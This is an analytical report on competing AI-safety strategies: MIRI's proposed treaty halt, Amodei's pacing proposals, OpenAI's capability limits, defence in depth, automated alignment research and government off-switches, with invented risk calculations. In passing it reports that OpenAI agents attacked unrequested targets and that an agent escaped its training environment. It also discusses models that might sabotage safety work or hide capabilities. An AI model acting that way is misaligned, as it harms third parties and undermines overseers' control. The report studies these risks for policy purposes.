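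Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raised a more basic objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). As he describes the fallback, the safety-minded companies first race to widen their lead. Just before AI becomes really dangerous, they agree on a pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one system safe, which they release at the last moment before their rivals catch up. He thinks this is in practice the same as the openly nationalist case for winning the race, because in both a small group decides that it is the good side and has to get there first.

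The fallback Buterin describes is closer to MIRI's old plan than the treaty is, because it too relies on one aligned system to protect the world. Alexander replied that this was not his first choice. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a passage in which he ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause agreed among the most safety-minded companies second. He accepts that the companies might fail to agree. Although he would prefer a pause, a company that followed his advice would still have to keep racing until the others were ready to stop.

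Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thought Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that one leading company announce that it has paused its largest training runs, and perhaps smaller-scale capabilities research too. The company would define the pause itself, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors, and would offer to adapt it later so that others could join. Its researchers would move to alignment or products instead of losing their jobs. If nobody followed, the company would resume training.

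This answers the charge that people who favour stopping have no plan if the race continues. The careful company would keep its staff, its income and its place in the industry, so Alexander's fallback would remain available. Whether it would keep its lead depends on how long it waits. Amodei wrote in late November that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Rivals might need longer than that to decide whether to follow, and governments almost certainly would. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but this did not test the idea, because the company stopped to improve security and alignment and did not make resuming depend on what others did.

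Irving also argues that a promise to pause on certain conditions, which may seem easier to get from a company than an outright pause, requires the company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why. Companies rarely do that. His own proposal has the same problem, because a company that paused first would have to decide whether anyone was following. It could set an end date in advance, but then its competitors would only have to wait.

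Lifland's plan applies a similar idea to a whole country. The United States would stop first, see how China responds, and resume if it had to. This removes some of the difficulty, because a law would bind all American companies and none would lose ground to another. The country's lead over China may also be longer than one company's lead over the next. Amodei put the lead over China at up to six to twelve months, which is still little time to negotiate a treaty.

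### How much the extra routes add

All these groups would be glad to see the United States and China stop the race together. Team Human asks for that outright, and Lifland considers it likely to be necessary. In that respect they are seeking the decisive agreement MIRI wants by different means, and like MIRI, they need both governments to act at about the same time.

Plans with several routes to a slowdown could make more kinds of progress before an international agreement, or without one. A single government can adopt licensing laws, chip tracking or limits on using AI for AI research, and tighten them over several years. A government that tracked its chips would also be much better prepared to join a halt, so these measures don't compete with MIRI's draft agreement unless politicians treat the measures as enough.

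However, the number of routes can give a false impression of safety, because many of them depend on the same first step. All three possible endings of Lifland's plan require an American government willing to pause its own companies first. If it refuses, his negotiations never start and the country is left with something like Plan C or D. FLI and ControlAI depend less on the American government at the beginning, since they can work in any capital, but they depend on it later, as long as most of the leading laboratories are American.

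How much a fallback is worth also depends on what someone believes about alignment. Lifland estimates a 50% chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan B and 25% under a race, so he has good reason to prepare for failed negotiations. Yudkowsky expects extinction whether a company builds superintelligence in one year or three, so for him all the outcomes after a failed deal are almost equally bad, and the value of Lifland's plan depends only on its chance of producing a treaty.

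## Companies and researchers who rely on many smaller safeguards

The campaigners and forecasters who want a slowdown all need at least one government to make a large change before anyone builds superintelligence. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI share much of their fear, and in the autumn of 2026 both asked for limits on how fast or how far AI should advance. But they intend to keep building more capable AI and add safeguards along the way. Some people who think about AI safety also doubt that any single event could make AI safe, because engineers have made other dangerous technologies safe without one.

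### Why Anthropic's chief executive would slow down but not stop

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the pause people proposed in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. The models of that year were too weak to deceive people or attack computer systems to any significant degree. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can do these things, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. He thinks companies could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and they spent that time on alignment.

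Two developments in 2026 persuaded Amodei. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and since about the summer it had advanced drastically faster. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, working together against targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

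He calls his remedy pacing, and he is explicit that it does not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, roughly the access of an employee. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way.
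- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators immediately. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed with the essay within hours, that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented, and that Washington then called it a hoax. The White House has since published an accord on superintelligence, which Amodei says advocates industry-wide steps similar to admitting evaluators.

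*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out the theory of change on which Amodei helped found Anthropic. He argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on how carefully companies train, test and guard their models, rather than being fixed, and that people can make it "very small" with the right choices.

He also thinks a careful company can make its rivals more careful by publishing safety methods for them to copy and by competing for staff who care about safety. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He reports that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a Race to the Top, and denies that it means hurrying to build a safe AI before somebody else builds an unsafe one. He admits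 that it works better for the company in the lead, and that a leading company speeds up the whole field.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment. He grants that good practice solves most problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that it will also work for superintelligence. He considers even the highest standard in Anthropic's "race to the top" woefully inadequate, so he thinks a company makes a bad trade if it pulls others toward that standard while speeding up the field.

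Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The danger from authoritarian states is a good reason for one country not to stop alone for long. It is a weaker argument against MIRI's draft agreement, which would also stop China, unless China could cheat undetected. Any halt would also mean losing some of AI's benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and a halt lasting decades could mean many more deaths like his. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo benefits and give up the American lead in AI, but they think racing to superintelligence would be worse.

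Most of the dispute is therefore about whether companies can build superintelligence safely after a year or two of extra work. MIRI's halt would be a great waste if they can, but otherwise most of the benefits Amodei hopes for will never arrive.

### What he wants in law, and what Anthropic does already

The sequel outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier, with five principles. Companies would have to:

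- assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and disclose serious incidents;
- submit their models to testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with the government able to block a release or even internal training;
- admit evaluators with roughly the access of an employee;
- wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones;
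- hold back any model that passes certain capability thresholds until safety and security have improved to match.

The waiting period is aimed at recursive self-improvement. Amodei wants to prevent the extreme case, in which each model builds its successor without any person understanding what the models are doing. He does not object to every use of AI in AI research, since companies have long used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

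He wants this federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. He adds, in passages Mowshowitz quotes and strongly agrees with, that a company that obeys the law should still be liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care.

Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the outline on its own, though Parekh notes that Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. For fourteen days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research to make later models more capable. It is delaying its next main training run until at least January and moving more than a hundred technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, where dozens had already gone. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse.

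A fourteen-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports him saying that it could get longer. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so investors do not seem to have considered the measures a great sacrifice.

In September, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei partly answers him in the sequel, where he now asks for a government that could overrule his own company. Until Congress passes a law granting that power, each company still decides how much to slow down and for how long.

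### How much time the measures would gain

Lifland supports the risk assessments, the testing and the evaluators, and calls the waiting period promising. He used the AI Futures Project's computer model of how quickly AI research might speed up as AI takes over the work to estimate how much a waiting period would delay two milestones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence itself.

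| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delay to superintelligence is longer than the wait because each successive model has to wait. The delay is limited because researchers keep working with the best model they already have, which is only slightly behind the new one. Lifland's figures are medians with a wide range of uncertainty. For the longer wait, he generously assumes that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The estimates all come from the same forecasting model, so they don't confirm each other.

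Postponing a training run does even less. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He suspects that his model slightly underestimates the effect.

Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not gain the extra year or two he had written about. If longer waits gained time at the same rate as a 60-day wait, a one-year delay would require a waiting period of nearly six months. The agency he proposes could impose a wait that long, but he has not yet asked for one.

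The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the fourteen-day wait. Like MIRI, he uses the image of a driver in fog near a cliff. He had likened the September proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour instead of stopping, and after reading the sequel he changed the 50 to 85. He supposes that full self-improvement would take six more generations of Anthropic's models to reach its most dangerous stage, which he considers optimistic, and the waits would then total twelve weeks.

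These objections would be much weaker if the measures became stricter, as Amodei says he wants, but Lifland's main objection, that a very small risk requires many years of slowdown, would remain. He does not think researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI helping them. Two extra years would be at least twice the American lead over China, which Amodei puts at rarely more than a year, so the United States would lose that lead unless China slowed down too.

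Amodei writes that a coordinated strategy would not sacrifice the American lead, and he counts on other ways to hold China back, such as tighter export controls on AI chips. These might stretch a one-year lead to two or three years, but they seem unlikely to stretch it to ten. Anyone who thinks alignment needs a decade therefore has to rely on international coordination, which Amodei put last in his September plan and, in Lifland's reading, hardly mentions in the sequel.

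They also disagree about what to limit. Amodei would block models that pass a capability threshold without enough safety, while Lifland sees more promise in a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Officials roughly know how to measure computing power, which is what a cap requires. Under a threshold, they would have to judge whether a model is safe enough, and Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature for them to do that without bitter arguments. He would still let the government block models, because he trusts the companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work.

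### OpenAI's moving limit

On the day Amodei's sequel appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They write that AI should "maximize human empowerment", and give this as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. They also say they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

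They propose that companies agree on a limit to how far AI's capabilities may exceed people's. The limit can rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They also propose that a company should have to show it has enough safeguards before moving past each capability threshold.

MIRI mainly fears a superintelligence with the wrong goals, but OpenAI's proposal would also limit one with the right goals. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes the argument that even a perfectly aligned AI, if it were vastly beyond human understanding, "may also be beyond our control". The limit is relative to people, so human enhancement would raise it. Soares and Yudkowsky also put their hope in enhancement, but they would stop AI in the meantime.

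OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". A company can calculate it during training, which is useful if the company may need to stop before training finishes.

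Perplexity has serious gaps as the basis of a legal limit. A perplexity score does not show how a model compares with a person at running a company or hacking into one. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI published the scores of its base models, which have not yet had the later training that makes them useful as agents. That training can add a great deal of ability without changing the base model's score, so a developer could stay within a perplexity limit and still produce a much more dangerous system.

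OpenAI wants the lowest threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is closer to the real concern but harder to quantify. OpenAI has not said where that threshold lies, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not. Downes (2026), in the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of "saying there are no limits". MIRI's draft agreement specifies the threshold, who checks compliance, and the consequences of a violation, and it looks much more frightening as a result.

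That is a fair description of the proposal as it stood on the day, but OpenAI has already slowed down once when it had a specific reason to. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its closed training environment. OpenAI says the pause had "a real competitive cost", and argues that companies therefore need common rules, since otherwise the cautious ones fall behind.

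OpenAI has appealed to governments as well as to other companies. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, the company has also called for an international body that could slow AI development. If such a body had inspectors and the power to stop a training run, it would resemble the one in MIRI's draft but be more permissive.

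### Many precautions instead of a heroic act

Amodei and Altman would still like a law or an agreement to set the pace. A more thorough alternative came up in the 2022 argument over what counts as a pivotal act, when one participant objected that people make complex systems such as nuclear plants safe through many ordinary interventions rather than heroic ones. A nuclear plant has several barriers between its fuel and the outside world, spare cooling systems, trained operators and regular inspections, and its designers assume that any one of these may fail. Engineers call this approach defence in depth. On this view, looking for the one act that will save the world distracts from the work that usually makes things safe.

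The reply was that AGI is a new kind of case and that vague hopes of gradual improvement can be a way to avoid making a plan.

There are good reasons to think AGI is different. Engineers made nuclear power safer partly by studying past accidents, but Yudkowsky expects the first such accident with a superintelligence to kill everyone. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents also did something close to looking for gaps between their barriers, which a reactor does not do.

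But those agents were far from superintelligent, and people did learn from them. Amodei treats the incident much as an aviation regulator would a crash, asking every company to act as if the failure had been its own. Defence in depth works well as long as such warnings come often and early. The danger is that safeguards tuned to weak systems will fail against a much stronger one, without a survivable accident first to reveal the weakness.

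The charge of vagueness was stronger in 2022 than it is now. A 60-day waiting period is specific enough that Lifland, Gould and Bostock could calculate its effects. The charge still largely applies to proposals for "adequate safeguards" at an unspecified threshold.

Some supporters of this approach want to strengthen society as a whole instead of relying on the companies that build AI. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called for work on resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from attacks and accidents. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* says the safer future is one in which power is widely spread, so that more of the world can help build a "resilience ecosystem". Spreading power in this way is nearly the opposite of having one laboratory carry out a pivotal act.

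Computer security already works in roughly this way. Thousands of organisations, rather than any single law or company, protect the internet by finding and repairing flaws, watching for intruders and restoring damaged systems. AI can help with all of these tasks. Parekh reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, with its own models doing much of the finding. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

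In the commentary on their draft agreement, Scher and colleagues answer that some technologies favour attackers. In those cases, giving everyone better tools makes the world less safe, even if most people use them for defence. Biological weapons may be an example, because someone could release a new pathogen long before doctors had made and distributed a vaccine. Similarly, an intruder needs only one flaw that the defenders missed.

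Nobody knows what the balance between offense and defense will be across all the relevant technologies, and it probably differs a lot from one to another. Resilience is therefore a poor substitute for limits on the most capable models, but it is still worth pursuing. Better computer security would make model weights harder to steal and rogue agents easier to contain, which would also be useful under a halt. Resilience also requires very little of any one actor. A hospital, for example, can secure its network without waiting for the Chinese government to act.

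MIRI's deeper objection is that people of ordinary intelligence designed all these precautions. If a superintelligence could find a way around each of them, adding more would not help much. Someone who expects AI to become superintelligent slowly, with many competing systems of similar ability, can hope that defenders with good AI will keep up, provided the defenders' AI is trustworthy.

### Whether handing alignment research to AI is a decisive step

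The companies hope that AI will speed up alignment research along with everything else. A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog says the company may be within a couple of years of building models that could automate much of AI research and development. If people rely heavily on automated alignment research, the post says, these models will take on the first "load-bearing" projects, whose results later safety would depend on. So it will soon matter whether such models would sabotage safety measures or hide what they can do. OpenAI, quoted in The Decoder, believes that by March 2028 AI may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research alongside its researchers.

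In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith calls the important milestone an "alignment MVP", after "minimum viable product". A laboratory that reached it could do at least as well at alignment as it would with human researchers alone, and much faster. If Carlsmith is right that this is possible, Lifland's many years of slowdown might shrink to a period that an American lead could cover.

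*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* describes the hope as a contest between two feedback loops. In one, better AI helps build still more capable AI, and in the other, it helps keep people safe, including through alignment research. Anthropic's fourteen-day wait favours the safety loop, because during the wait the company may use a new model for safety and security work but not for capabilities research. It also means that alignment researchers may start using a model when they have had the least time to find out whether they can trust it.

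Scher and colleagues consider it an irresponsible gamble to rely on automated alignment research. The central difficulty is checking the work, because nobody can safely run a superintelligence to test an alignment method the way a programmer runs code to test it. Carlsmith first examines this problem for AI that is not plotting against anyone, because even an honest system may produce research that looks convincing but is wrong. Checking the work would be much harder if the system wanted to mislead people.

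Using AI systems to do alignment research looks a lot like a decisive step. A company whose systems did decades of this work in a short time would change humanity's chances as much as the fifty fast researchers in Arbital's example. The plan would also depend on few actors, since only a leading laboratory would have such systems. A partial success could be worse than none if people trusted a subtly flawed method. The plan also resembles MIRI's old one, and here the one very large task would be solving alignment.

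Unlike burning GPUs, automated alignment research doesn't require attacking anyone, and it can happen gradually. Researchers can give AI small problems whose answers they can check, then slightly larger ones, and companies can examine each other's results. Carlsmith adds that automated research would be useful even if it never solved alignment, because it could produce evidence of danger. Such evidence might persuade governments to accept a halt.

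As long as people can check each answer, the process is gradual and a mistake is usually reversible. The decisive moment comes when a company relies on safety research that none of its staff can evaluate. OpenAI's proposal would guard against this if it kept to a limit based on whether people can still monitor the models. But the limit is supposed to rise as safety methods improve, and AI may be developing those improvements. Someone would then have to decide whether to raise the limit based on safety research by the same systems it restricts.

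Neither company has explained how it would make that decision. This suggests that neither has a decisive act in mind, but also that neither has planned for the point at which it may need one. Mowshowitz has a similar complaint about the larger question of whether people would end up handing the future to AI. Many people in the field say they oppose this, but he replies that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan", since strong forces would push toward a handover once superintelligence existed, even if it were aligned.

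The companies' promises could also lead them to a halt. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, and Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control. If researchers reached a threshold and could not show that going further was safe, a company that kept its word would have to stop there. It could not hold back for long while its rivals continued, so it would need the other American companies to stop too, and then the Chinese ones. Governments would then have to negotiate something like MIRI's treaty, with more capable AI already in use and less time to agree.

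## What a partial or temporary halt would be worth

Governments that try to stop AI might achieve a halt that lasts five years instead of decades, or they might set up a system of inspections and never use it to stop anything. MIRI and the other groups disagree most about how much such a result would be worth. It is reasonable to rely entirely on one agreement if a partial result is worth almost nothing, but a mixture of smaller measures is the better plan if it is worth a lot.

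### Five steps or five layers

Suppose, for illustration, that a halt needs five things to go right, including an agreement between two governments and a thorough search for chips. If each has an independent 80 percent chance, the chance that all five go right is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent.

Now suppose there are five independent layers of protection, and each removes 20 percent of the risk that reaches it. The same multiplication now gives the share of the risk that remains, 33 percent. The layers therefore remove two-thirds of the danger, whereas the halt fails two times out of three.

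The halt fails if any of its five requirements fails completely, whereas if one of the five layers turns out to be useless, the other four still cut the risk to 41 percent of its original level.

This makes the layers look good, but it leaves out how much a halt would achieve if it worked. It also assumes that each layer removes a fifth of the risk.

### When it pays to bet on a halt

For a fairer comparison, again with invented figures, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50 percent if people do nothing more. A mixed plan would lower it to 40 percent. A campaign that put everything into a halt would lower it to 5 percent if it succeeded and leave it at 50 percent if it failed. If the campaign's chance of success is p, the overall risk is 50 − 45p percent. That is lower than the mixed plan's 40 percent when p is more than 10/45, or about 22 percent.

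A failed campaign might also do some good or some harm, which changes the answer a great deal:

| Risk if the campaign fails | Overall risk (percent) | The bet beats the mixed plan if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45 − 40p | 12.5% |
| 50% | 50 − 45p | 22% |
| 55% | 55 − 50p | 30% |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives examples of both. If nobody heeds a campaign for a pause and no catastrophe follows, people may ignore later warnings. The campaign may also convince governments that AI is strategically important and make them compete harder. But officials who reject a pause might pay for more safety research as a more acceptable alternative. Nobody has measured any of these effects, and five points either way is enough to move the threshold from 12.5 to 30 percent.

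The threshold also depends on how much the mixed plan would achieve. Suppose someone with views like Yudkowsky's puts the risk at 95 percent, thinks a mixed plan would only lower it to 94, and expects a halt to lower it to 50. Betting on the halt then makes sense if its chance of success is just over 2 percent. MIRI could therefore think its policy work would probably fail and still choose it. Someone else might put the risk at 20 percent and expect a mixed plan to lower it to 12 and a halt to lower it to 5. That person should want better than even odds of success before betting on the halt.

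### Failures that come together

So far, this report has treated each requirement and each layer as succeeding or failing independently, which is unrealistic. If the American and Chinese leaders were badly frightened, they would be more likely to sign an agreement, pay for the search for chips, and enforce the limits on research.

Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the leaders are frightened, and that each of the five requirements has a 95 percent chance of being met if they are and a 45 percent chance if they are not. Each requirement still has an 80 percent chance on average. But because the requirements tend to be met together, the chance that all five are met is 55 percent, compared with 33 percent if they were independent.

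The same effect makes layers less effective together. Suppose 70 percent of the risk comes from AI so capable that each layer has only a 5 percent chance of stopping it, and the rest comes from weaker systems that each layer has a 55 percent chance of stopping. Each layer alone would still remove 20 percent of the risk, but all five together would now leave 55 percent of it.

MIRI objects to piling up precautions because a superintelligence could find a way around each of them, which would be a failure of this kind. In the extreme case, whatever gets past one layer gets past them all, so five layers are no better than one and 80 percent of the risk remains. The objection is strongest against layers that all depend on outwitting the AI, and weaker against a limit on computing power, which works by preventing anyone from building such a system.

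Mixed plans have the same weakness politically. A government that refuses a halt is probably also less willing to pass strong licensing laws, so the smaller measures may be weakest when there is no halt and people need them most.

### What five years would buy

Scher and colleagues write that stopping for about five years "might reduce risk substantially compared to the current race", but might not be enough. They advise world leaders to weigh the risks and benefits of different lengths. This position is more flexible than MIRI's communications strategy. Scher and colleagues prefer an agreement that can last for decades, mainly because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and leaders could still shorten a long halt if alignment turned out to be easier.

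The benefit of a five-year halt depends on how quickly researchers make AI safer. The table starts from an invented risk of 50 percent and assumes that the risk falls by a fixed fraction each year, as in Bostrom's simplest model.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk after 5 years | Risk after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 41% |
| 10% | 30% | 6% |
| 50% | 1.6% | Almost none |

In the middle row, five years would remove much of the danger but leave much of it in place, which fits Scher and colleagues' view. In the top row, even twenty years would achieve little. Anyone who thinks progress is that slow needs a way to speed it up as well as more time, which is why Soares and Yudkowsky put their hope in smarter people.

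Bostrom asks how long it would be best to wait before launching superintelligence, counting only the interests of people now alive. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal disease. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, and that medicine developed with it might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, a launch would lengthen the average life as long as the risk of killing everyone was below about 97 percent, because even a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years averages out to 42 years.

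Waiting makes the launch safer, but about 170,000 people die each day in the meantime. Bostrom writes m₀ for the present yearly death rate (1/40) and m₁ for the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If the initial risk is p and falls by a fraction g each year, with r = −ln(1 − g), the best delay in years is

(1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. For an initial risk of 50 percent, the formula gives a little over nine years if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, and just under four if it halves each year. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, the formula gives no delay at all, because so many people would die while waiting for so little extra safety.

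This argument is weaker against MIRI than it looks, because Bostrom deliberately leaves out people not yet born. He notes that his earlier work found that very long delays could be best if those people count. Anyone who minds extinction partly because it would prevent all future generations should be willing to wait much longer than his formula suggests.

He also thinks the best time to pause is late, once developers have a system capable of AGI but before they release it widely. Researchers could then study the real system and perhaps use it to help with safety work. He supposes that their progress would be very fast for some weeks or months, fast for about another year, and slower after that. Under those assumptions, the best pause often lasts from a few months to a few years. But he assumes the burst of progress, and no evidence yet shows that it would happen.

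Scher and colleagues would not wait that long, because nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will develop dangerous abilities. Bostrom's late pause depends on developers recognising the right moment and safely containing the system while they study it. OpenAI's agents did not stay contained in the summer of 2026, and they were much weaker than the systems he has in mind. But Bostrom reasonably worries that people who saw no benefit from an early pause might refuse to pause again when it mattered more.

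### Breakout and rebound

A member could end a halt by openly breaking it. Scher and colleagues admit that letting countries keep their chips makes this easier. If governments had dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. With the chips still in place, a government that took over 100,000 H100s in its own monitored data centres could complete a training run as large as the biggest of 2025 in about two months, at the chip speeds that Scher and colleagues assume.

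Scher and colleagues accept this danger so that people can keep using existing AI. They are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement would be enough to stop a rogue state.

Some readers of *AI 2040* wanted governments to go further and destroy many existing chips, chip factories and the machines that equip them. Someone replied that this might be as good as a managed slowdown or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips might then be close to automating AI research while diplomats were still arguing about how to restart it. Destroying chips would therefore slow anyone who openly broke the halt, but it would also make any hidden chips more valuable.

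If governments ended a halt without such a breakout, AI might still advance faster than before. Bostrom warns of an overhang, meaning hardware and training methods that improve during a pause while nobody uses them to build stronger models. Suppose, using an invented rate, that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years. After a five-year halt, companies could train with four times the computing power for the same money, even before counting better methods. They might then go through several generations of models quickly, leaving people less time to learn from the weaker ones.

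A halt that stopped only large training runs would be especially likely to end this way. The draft agreement also restricts research on AI methods and better chips, so the overhang should be smaller if those restrictions hold.

wolajacy, who thinks investment would be hard to restart after a pause, predicts the opposite. A pause would probably bring an "AI winter", in which only Moore's law (the steady improvement of chips) would still drive AI forward. That would make a temporary halt much more useful to anyone who wants time for alignment. Five years of halt might delay superintelligence by ten or fifteen, and progress would start again slowly.

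Investors are more likely to stay away if a halt ends in an orderly way. If it collapsed because the United States and China suspected each other of cheating, both governments would have reason to fund the next training runs themselves. That would be the worst way for a halt to end, and AI development would therefore probably also rebound fastest after it.

*AI 2040* proposes slowing AI down partly to avoid this all-or-nothing pattern, and the post *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* also favors slowing progress over stopping it. One participant in that discussion preferred to wait for broad agreement that people scientifically understand the most powerful existing AI before going further. In practice, this would mean a series of temporary halts. Each would be worth something by itself, because people would understand the current systems better even if they never agreed on the next halt.

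### An off-switch without a halt

Governments would gain something from building an off-switch even if they never used it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the 2025 research agenda from MIRI's governance team, describes one that could stop either particular activities or all frontier development. Governments could use it first to deal with an emergency, such as an AI that had escaped from its developers, then for a pause of months or years, and finally for a moratorium that might last decades.

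Governments could build an off-switch without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. The monitoring it requires would also help prevent terrorists from obtaining dangerous AI, so people who reject MIRI's view of alignment might want an off-switch too. In its 2026 summary of the agenda, MIRI suggests that a disaster might persuade governments to pause briefly, and that they could use the pause to prepare a lasting moratorium. The United States might also halt briefly on its own if it was confident that other countries' AI was not yet a threat, and use the halt as leverage in negotiations.

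Using the invented figures again, suppose there is an even chance that a clear warning comes in time and, if it does, an even chance that governments use the off-switch. There is then a one-in-four chance that the risk falls from 50 to 5 percent, which makes the overall risk about 39 percent. That is slightly lower than the mixed plan's 40 percent, even though governments would probably never use the off-switch. A campaign that failed to win a halt but left an off-switch behind would therefore have done considerable good.

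Building the ability to halt AI development would be difficult even if governments never used it. In a footnote to its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI asks for international controls "sufficient for halting the development of any dangerous AI development activity". Governments would have to find most of the chips and agree on inspections, as they would under the draft agreement. The only step they would skip is ordering a halt. That makes a large political difference, because companies could keep their products and plans until governments gave the order.

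An off-switch might also come too late. MIRI points out that a disaster may arrive without any survivable warning, and falling compute needs would make the switch less effective each year. The switch could be abused, too. The governance team rates the risk that a halt would lock in a harmful regime as medium, but the other risks of a halt as low. It hopes that several countries could prevent abuse by controlling the switch together.

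### What would end a halt

Somebody would have to decide when MIRI's open-ended halt was over. Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions, while leaving the details open:

- alignment researchers have successfully solved problems in their field for years;
- experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence;
- strong controls prevent people from misusing or spreading dangerous AI;
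- a development project under worldwide monitoring is ready to proceed with caution.

World leaders might also want progress on unemployment and the concentration of power before they let development resume. Since the Executive Council acts only by consensus, either the United States or China could presumably block an end to the halt.

The first two conditions are hard to test. During a halt, researchers could build a track record only with models that the agreement permits, and methods that work on those models might fail on a superintelligence. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) says safe development requires progress in making AI safe, the ability to judge how risky a step would be, and the ability to hold back when necessary. A halt supplies the third but only gives researchers time to work on the other two. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but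 writes in a personal capacity, focused more on those two in his earlier essays.

The evidence from safety tests might be weak. In one model in Bostrom's paper, a system's chance of failing each test equals its risk of causing a catastrophe, so a system with a 20 percent risk would pass four tests out of five on average. Such tests would usually reveal a terrible system but could not reliably distinguish a 20 percent risk from a 10 percent one. They are still useful, because developers who launch sooner after good results and wait longer after bad ones do better than those who launch on a fixed date.

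PauseAI, a campaign group, goes further than the draft. It accepts that alignment may be unsolvable, and thinks that if so, governments should never allow anyone to train such systems. In The Real AI's *What happens after we stop AI?*, a supporter of a halt argues that people can work out later how to use the time, because "the house is on fire". Acting first is reasonable in a fire, but firefighters know what counts as putting one out, and it is less clear what would count as ending the danger from AI.

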